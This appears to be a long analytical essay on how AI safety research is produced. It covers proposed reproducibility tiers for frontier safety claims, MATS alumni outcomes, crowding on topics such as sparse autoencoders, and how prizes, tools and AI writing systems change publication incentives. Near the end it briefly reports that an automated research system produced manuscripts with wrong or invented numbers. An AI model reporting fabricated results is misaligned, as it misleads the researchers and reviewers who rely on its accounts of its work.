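Replicating a result requires knowing how the original team got it. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (May 2026) want NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, to make disclosing this a condition of acceptance. Their proposal would cover papers that argue that a highly capable model is below some threshold of danger, has adequate protections or is fit for release. It would exclude papers that only report a score.

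They argue that, contrary to the usual pattern, more important results are now published less openly. A paper on image recognition normally comes with code and a fixed test set, while a statement that outside testers found no meaningful help with biological weapons may come without the testing procedure or the threshold. They regard the release of Claude Mythos Preview as unusually open, but outsiders still could not reproduce the claims that mattered for safety. Anthropic had published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK's AI Security Institute had run its own evaluation, but key parts of the risk assessment remained redacted.

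Authors would have to list each safety claim, say what someone would need in order to check it, and put it in one of three tiers.

| Tier | What authors share | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Prompts, code, scoring rules and model versions, enough to rerun the test | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | The same material, but only with a confidential panel or approved auditors | Strong conclusions, with stated limits |
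| Restricted | The claim and the reasons for secrecy | Context only, and never a claim that a model is safe to release |

The restricted tier matters most because it lets a company keep a dangerous test secret but gives the company no scientific credit for passing it. Reviewers could challenge the choice of tier, since authors might otherwise claim a test is too dangerous to share just to avoid the work of sharing it.

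The rule would make replications easier, but wouldn't give researchers more credit for them. It also wouldn't cover most papers on emergent misalignment, because they describe how models behave and don't certify that any model is safe. It could cover a paper claiming that its remedy is adequate for a highly capable model.

### What training programmes report

Training is harder to value than replication because its benefits come later and appear in other people's papers. MATS, the 12-week mentoring programme that produced the attention-probe paper, has the most published data. According to its *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 people have taken part since late 2021 and have helped write more than 220 papers, and 75% of alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security.

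That page doesn't explain how the 75% was obtained. Some other sources give a little more detail about their figures. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports a 2024 survey, and *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers fellows who stayed on for further months of research. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked up 647 alumni and current participants of nine fellowships, about a third of them from MATS.

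| Group | Share in safety work | How the figure was gathered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni from the first four cohorts | 78% | Survey that 46% of them answered | *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* |
| MATS fellows about five months after the 2024 extension | 61% full time | Interviews and surveys | *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* |
| MATS alumni who graduated before 2025 | 80% | Not stated | MATS, in a notice for its summer 2026 programme |
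| All MATS alumni, 2026 | 75% | Not stated | MATS |
| Alumni of nine fellowships | About 80% | LinkedIn profiles, judged by eye | Clay |

The figures agree fairly well, but they may all be too high, because people who have left the field have less reason to answer a survey about it or to mention an old fellowship on LinkedIn. If 46% of alumni answered the 2024 survey and 78% of those were in safety work, the share of all alumni in safety work could be anywhere from 36% to 90%. It is probably nearer the top of that range, since many people in safety jobs are also too busy to answer surveys.

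MATS names dozens of employers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and research groups such as Redwood Research, but doesn't say how many alumni each has hired. Clay found that most alumni still in safety worked for non-profits, and estimated that about 4.5% of all alumni were at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. In the 2024 survey, three people described their work as advancing AI capabilities, two of them in pretraining at Anthropic.

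*Where do MATS alumni go?* reports a later survey of 123 alumni, in which 32 credited MATS with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to what the field can do, whereas a stronger CV or a reference may only decide which of two equally good people gets a job, although it can also help an employer avoid hiring the wrong person. The analysis doesn't help establish where alumni work, because its table places 94% of one cohort at safety organisations and 100% of the same cohort at leading AI companies.

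In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya describes a 2023 survey by the funder now called Coefficient Giving. It covered people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked what had most influenced their careers, 60% of the 329 respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the funder supported. A quarter named a university group, a fifth named the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and only 2% named MATS, which was then barely two years old. The funder was assessing its own grants, and it surveyed few people whom the programmes had failed to interest. Still, the answers suggest that many people enter the field through conversations and advice, before they have written a paper.

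### Does training need a crowded topic?

Even if writing papers is excellent training, that justifies choosing a crowded topic only to the extent that it trains people better than a neglected one. Suppose, in invented units, that a beginner's paper on sparse autoencoders yields 5 units of training and no useful result. If the same beginner would get 4 units of training from a neglected topic and also produce 2 units of useful research, the neglected topic is worth more overall, by 6 units to 5. Rando's wish that people would learn on more promising problems follows the same reasoning.

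One reply is that the difference in training can be large. Beginners need a problem they can afford to work on, results within days, and a supervisor who can tell a discovery from a bug. A student who spends a year stuck on a theorem about agents, with nobody nearby who understands it, may prove nothing and learn only 1 unit's worth, in which case the crowded topic would have been much the better choice.

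Employers have also wanted the skills that crowded topics teach. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with MATS co-executive director Ryan Kidd, the host reports that "iterators", people who develop an existing line of research through repeated experiments, have historically been in the highest demand. That is starting to change as organisations grow and AI systems take over more of the programming. If this continues, another competent experiment on a familiar method will be worth less as practice, because an AI system could run it.

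The supply of supervisors partly depends on which topics are already crowded. Someone who learned by working on sparse autoencoders can later supervise others on that topic, so supervisors accumulate in crowded topics while neglected ones stay short of them. A funder might change this by paying a few experienced people to take students on a neglected topic, if such people exist.

Beginners don't always need a well-studied problem. MATS says its fellows helped develop several new lines of research, including emergent misalignment and inoculation prompting, a proposed remedy for it. This is the programme's own account, and it doesn't separate the fellows' ideas from their mentors'. Still, it suggests that beginners can work on a new topic if they have an experienced mentor.

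Beginners also write some of their papers before any training. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in MATS's summer 2026 cohort, and the podcast's host says applicants practically need some tangible research output to get in. *MATS fellow selection* (2026) reports that an applicant's publication record was the most consistent signal in its data. For every person admitted, about 17 others had a reason to produce something quickly on a topic with public code. They may have learned from the work, but the need for a visible result would have drawn them to easy topics whether or not they did.

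MATS's own papers can explain only a small part of the crowding. There are 220 in total, about a sixth as many as the safety papers Silva counted at ten conferences in 2025 alone. Universities train far more people than MATS but publish much less about what their students do next.

Replication may be the best use of a beginner's time on a crowded topic, because it trains the beginner while checking a published result. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each model for only about 40 steps on 5,400 examples of code. A student could repeat this on a small new model and soon see whether the effect appears. Either result would be useful if nobody had tried that model. Using the largest models would cost much more. The student would also need a supervisor who values careful work even when the effect doesn't appear, since admissions panels may not.

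### How to find out whether training works

If crowded topics are good training, people who start on them should later move to harder or less crowded ones. Counting how many of them stay in safety work doesn't test this, because someone who publishes a tenth variation on the same method counts as a success. A better test would be to track each person's papers for three or four years and record how crowded each topic was and whether the work became more ambitious.

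It would also need a comparison group. People who apply to MATS already want to work on AI safety, and many would have managed it without help. Clay calls the question of what they would have done without MATS the "Golden Egg" and leaves it open. The natural comparison is between the last applicants admitted and the first turned away, and MATS has the records for it. In summer 2026 its mentors ranked applicants, and about 63 people were placed on the waiting list.

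Those people were probably much like the ones who just got in. *MATS fellow selection* found that application details explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. This shows only that applications predict poorly among those admitted, who were already a select group. The comparison should therefore be limited to applicants near the cut-off on the same mentor's list.

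One cohort would be too small. With 63 people on each side, and about half of them moving to less crowded topics, the difference would have to be about 25 percentage points for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Combining four cohorts would reduce that to about 12 points. Rejected applicants may also get in later. According to *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Researchers could compare people by their first admissions decision, whatever happened afterwards, but that would make the programme's effect look smaller than it is.

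The comparison would measure what the programme does for the last people admitted, which a funder needs to know before paying for more places. It would reveal little about the most gifted fellows, who were never near the cut-off. If the last fellows admitted moved to neglected topics more often than the people who just missed out, the training could justify their early papers on crowded topics. If they mostly kept writing papers on the topics they started with, the programme would be making those topics more crowded.

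## How does a crowd respond when costs, rewards or evidence change?

A change in effort, rewards or evidence can reveal differences between topics that look the same in a single year's figures. In the entry model, the steady topic and the fading topic each had 100 papers when a paper took 2 units of effort. If a paper requires only 1 unit, each topic grows to 112 papers. The 12 new papers add about 18 units of value in the steady topic and almost none in the fading one.

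If papers become easier to produce or better rewarded while the problem stays the same, and the extra papers add no useful results, ease of publishing probably attracted them. Bad news about a method is another test, because people who came for its usefulness should then leave or find another use for it.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a new free tool halves the work needed to produce a paper on topic A but doesn't help with topic B.

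| | Topic A (tool) | Topic B (no tool) | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | 100 to 220 (+120) | 100 to 120 (+20) | +100 |
| Results that others adopt | 5 to 6 (+1) | 5 to 6 (+1) | 0 |

This method, called difference-in-differences, uses topic B's growth to estimate what would have happened to topic A without the tool. By that estimate, the tool added about 100 papers and no adopted results. Useful work should also have benefited when experiments needed fewer resources, so the lack of added results is some evidence that the extra papers were not useful.

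The estimate assumes that A and B would have grown alike without the tool, and that the tool didn't draw people away from B. If 20 of A's new papers came from researchers who would otherwise have written about B, then B would have reached 140 papers without the tool. A would presumably have reached 140 too, so the tool added 80 papers to A and took 20 from B, a net gain of 60 for the field.

If other people need two years to adopt a result, everything they adopt in the tool's first year comes from papers that predate the tool. A fair comparison gives each year's papers the same number of years to be adopted.

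With counts this small, a single pair of topics also can't rule out a modest benefit. If the extra 100 papers had been as useful as the old ones, we would expect 11 adopted results in A, but chance alone would give six or fewer about 8% of the time. If they had been half as useful, six or fewer would turn up about a quarter of the time. We would also learn little from the comparison if the companies adopting results had time to try only six a year.

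### Finding a topic to compare

Topics in AI research rarely grow at a steady pace, which makes it hard to find a good topic B. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, tracked keywords in 80,814 papers from five large conferences between 2017 and 2025. Many topics stayed marginal for years and then surged within one to three years. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images and other media, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025, but reinforcement learning grew steadily. Mechanistic interpretability seems to be starting a similar surge, with 13 papers in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025.

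Fast-growing topics often stop growing without warning. Khanbayov and Kurban used data up to 2021 to define the signs that a topic is about to take off, such as rapid growth at several conferences. Of the 71 topics that showed these signs in 2022, only 19 at least tripled by 2025. Federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on many separate devices, was not among the 19 and peaked at 2.5 times its 2022 level. Topics with the same history can diverge for reasons unrelated to any tool or prize, so a convincing study of a tool's or prize's effect would need many topics that had one and many that didn't.

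### When the reward rises

The best evidence on rewards comes from prizes. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, studied 405 prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each prize to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers, 11,539 in all. They matched each of these topics with five others from the same discipline that were not linked to a prize but had grown in the same way over the ten years before the prize, on six measures that included papers, citations and newcomers.

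The prizewinning topics began to pull ahead the year after the award. Ten years later, they had 40% more papers than their matched topics, 37% more newcomers and 47% more of the discipline's most cited scientists. Nearly half the newcomers were publishing their first paper. Topics grew most when the prize was for recent work. Research funding doesn't seem to explain the growth, at least for the 2,853 topics with US National Institutes of Health grants, where funding stayed flat after the prize.

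So researchers appear to follow prestige. Jin and colleagues call the relationship between prizes and topic growth non-causal, since committees may pick topics that insiders already expect to grow, and matching topics on past growth can't rule this out. Two fifths of the prizewinning topics didn't outgrow their matches. A prize is also evidence that experts consider a topic important, so it might attract people who want to be useful as well as those who want a career.

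The study has no count of useful results, so we know that the crowd grew but not what the additional papers were worth. Yearly citations rose by 33%, somewhat less than papers did, and citations tend to rise in any growing topic.

A new safety track at a conference, or a call for safety papers, would raise rewards in a similar way. Nobody seems to have published a before-and-after comparison of either. Such a study wouldn't be hard to start, because a call usually names its topics, so researchers could compare submissions on those topics with submissions on safety topics it left out.

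Conferences have also made some papers harder to submit. For 2027, ICLR limited every author to 20 papers and "new authors" to one. If most of a topic's crowd are beginners writing easy papers, the limit should reduce submissions on that topic more than on others. Nobody appears to have checked this for safety topics either.

### When papers become cheaper

In December 2025 Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2*, which closely resembles the free tool in the worked example. It contains sparse autoencoders for every layer of the company's Gemma 3 models, along with transcoders, related networks that imitate a step of the model's computation. Google DeepMind trained more than a trillion parameters and stored about 110 petabytes of data, far more than a student could afford, but anyone can now start from the trained networks.

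The release should have made papers on sparse autoencoders easier to produce without helping much with papers on other methods, such as linear probes. A study could compare papers on the two methods before and after December 2025. No one has done this yet, and a year is probably too short to see which results people adopt. The extra papers may still be useful. Google DeepMind credits the first Gemma Scope with enabling research on hallucination and on secret information stored in a model, though this is the company's own account.

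AI systems that write papers and run experiments are lowering costs much more widely. According to *KnowMe Paper Radar* (2026), the number of computer-science papers in a preprint archive grew by 9.5% a year in 2020–2022 and 25.2% a year in 2023–2025. Growth at ICLR is steeper. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) gives these figures. The last column comes from simulations fitted to each year's ratings.

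| Conference year | Papers reviewed | Chance that ICLR rejects a paper in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 13% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 15% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 25% |

The 2027 total is about 14,000 above the trend of 2023 to 2025. Arbuzov and colleagues say that nothing in their data tests the obvious explanation, AI writing tools. There is direct evidence that some authors used AI carelessly, because ICLR (2026) rejected papers without review when its chairs confirmed that the papers cited invented references. But this doesn't show how many papers would have existed without AI.

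Between 2023 and 2025, when ICLR's rating scale didn't change, the share of papers with an average rating of 6 or more fell from 21% to 13%, although their number rose from about 1,015 to about 1,485. ICLR therefore reviewed 6,590 more papers and got about 470 more well-rated ones, or 7% of the increase. This means the marginal paper was about a third as likely to reach that rating as the average paper of 2023. Reviewers may have become less generous, however, and their ratings measure what earns credit rather than what proves useful. The figures also cover all of machine learning, and nobody seems to have repeated the calculation for safety papers.

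A flood of papers can also change the rewards. In simulations with the acceptance rate fixed at 32%, a paper in the top tenth was 55 percentage points more likely to be accepted than an average paper in 2023, but 43 points more likely in 2027. Most of the 2027 drop came from fewer reviews per paper and a coarser rating scale. A smaller advantage gives researchers less reason to spend another six months on a paper.

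### When reviewers adapt as well

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* models this feedback. Authors choose between exploratory work and work designed to get accepted. Reviewers choose between checking carefully and judging quickly from outward signs of quality. In the main example, an acceptance is worth 1 to an author, and the cost of writing is 0.1 for a paper designed for acceptance and 0.2 for an exploratory one. The table shows the chance of acceptance minus this cost.

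| Type of paper | Payoff under careful review | Payoff under quick review |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for acceptance | 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 | 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55 |
| Exploratory | 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25 |

Authors do better with exploratory work as long as fewer than a quarter of reviews are quick. Reviewers start to prefer quick judgements once more than half the authors write for acceptance, because the workload has grown. The field can settle into a stable state with exploratory work and careful reviews, or into one with papers written for acceptance and quick reviews.

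Both states accept 65% of papers, so someone counting publications would see no difference between them. But if a paper designed for acceptance has 0.6 times the scientific value of an exploratory one, the value per submission is 0.65 in the first state and 0.39 in the second.

The effect of AI lowering research costs depends on which kind of work becomes cheaper. If AI halves only the cost of papers designed for acceptance, researchers abandon exploratory work once an eighth of reviews are quick. If it also halves the cost of exploratory work, they abandon that work only once three eighths are quick, so the better state, in which researchers explore, becomes more secure. These thresholds follow from payoffs chosen for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

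The model also complicates the test. Once a field has settled into the worse state, restoring the old costs doesn't reverse the change, because each side has adapted to the other. A crowd that came for easy papers could therefore stay after the papers stop being easy, so its staying would be poor evidence that the topic is valuable.

Early research systems produced papers with serious faults. The same paper describes an evaluation of Sakana's AI Scientist in which five of twelve experiments failed because of coding errors, and four of the seven finished manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. Newer systems are much more capable, so those rates are out of date. A more lasting problem is that flaws are hard to detect from the manuscript alone. In a 2026 audit cited in the paper, auditors who saw only the manuscripts detected flaws with 53.7% accuracy, compared with 81.5% when they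 also had records of how the system did the work.

AI should reduce the effort of research most on topics where a computer can score the result, such as jailbreaks, and least on topics like scalable oversight. That would give researchers a natural comparison within AI safety, but the problems themselves have also changed. As Silva points out, work on red-teaming and safeguards grew as companies deployed chat models, and a surge in jailbreak papers could be a sensible response to a more pressing problem.

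### When the news about a method is bad

Sparse autoencoders should be a good case for the last kind of test, because we know roughly when the bad news arrived. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga describes great excitement in 2023 and 2024, growing doubts, and a turning point in March 2025, when Google DeepMind's team published its negative results. After that, people told agarriga that the method didn't work, implying that it was time to move on.

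Nobody seems to have counted all the papers before and after that date. The nearest substitute is *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies. The table shows some of its subjects. One further study dates from 2023.

| Main subject | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to 12 October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New autoencoder designs | 5 | 12 | 10 |
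| Safety and alignment | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Text analysis | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Speech, images and other media | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| All studies, including other subjects | 18 | 53 | 66 |

The table shows no sign that researchers left in large numbers. But Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that it isn't a growth curve. They selected the studies for a survey, and they date a 2024 preprint to 2025 if it was formally published then, so some of the later studies began before the bad news. Rapid background growth could also hide a real effect of the news. If a topic would have grown from 27 papers to 143, but the news prevented 30% of those 143, the topic would still have reached about 100 papers and looked like a boom.

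The mix of subjects may be more informative than the total. New designs fell from 28% of the studies in 2024 to 15% in 2026, which would fit a shift from refining the method to applying it. The largest increase was in speech, images and other media. Researchers may have found better uses there, or applying an old method to a new kind of data may simply make an easy paper. Text analysis, which is closest to the use that Peng and colleagues recommended, fell from five studies to two, but with counts this small, a few more or fewer papers would change the trend.

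We know more about particular groups. Lee Sharkey's group gave up on sparse autoencoders for theoretical reasons, according to agarriga, and began to break down a model's weights instead of its activations. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes the Google DeepMind team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering towards tasks on which it can test whether a method helps. The team still had some use for sparse autoencoders. Five months after the negative results, Nanda and Lewis Smith were supervising *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* (2025), which used them to explore collections of text. Researchers who care about results would plausibly do the same, dropping the uses that failed and trying others.

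Work on sparse autoencoders continued elsewhere. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included new work on them in June. The series is meant partly for findings that the team is unlikely ever to turn into a paper, which is modest evidence that some of the remaining interest doesn't depend on publishing. Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding* lists the negative results among its critiques and estimates that the topic has 50 to 100 full-time researchers, but one estimate can't show whether the number was rising or falling.

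Even a clear decline would be hard to interpret. agarriga attributes much of the original excitement to Nanda's enthusiasm and the many young researchers Nanda was mentoring. If those researchers left when Nanda did, they may have been following their mentor rather than the evidence. Researchers also need an alternative to move to. At CVPR, a computer vision conference, papers on neural radiance fields, a way of reconstructing 3D scenes, peaked at 31 in 2023 and then declined as a rival technique took off. Someone who accepts the criticism of sparse autoencoders but sees no better way to find unknown concepts, which is roughly agarriga's position, has a good reason to stay.

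A better test would compare papers on detecting or steering known concepts, which were the subject of most of the bad news, with papers on discovering unknown ones. Both kinds use the same tools, benefited equally from Gemma Scope 2 and share whatever prestige the topic has. If researchers respond to evidence, the first kind should have declined relative to the second since March 2025. A reasonable place to start would be the register released by Lamsiyah and colleagues, which records how each study uses its features. Its dates would need to be changed to those of the first preprints.
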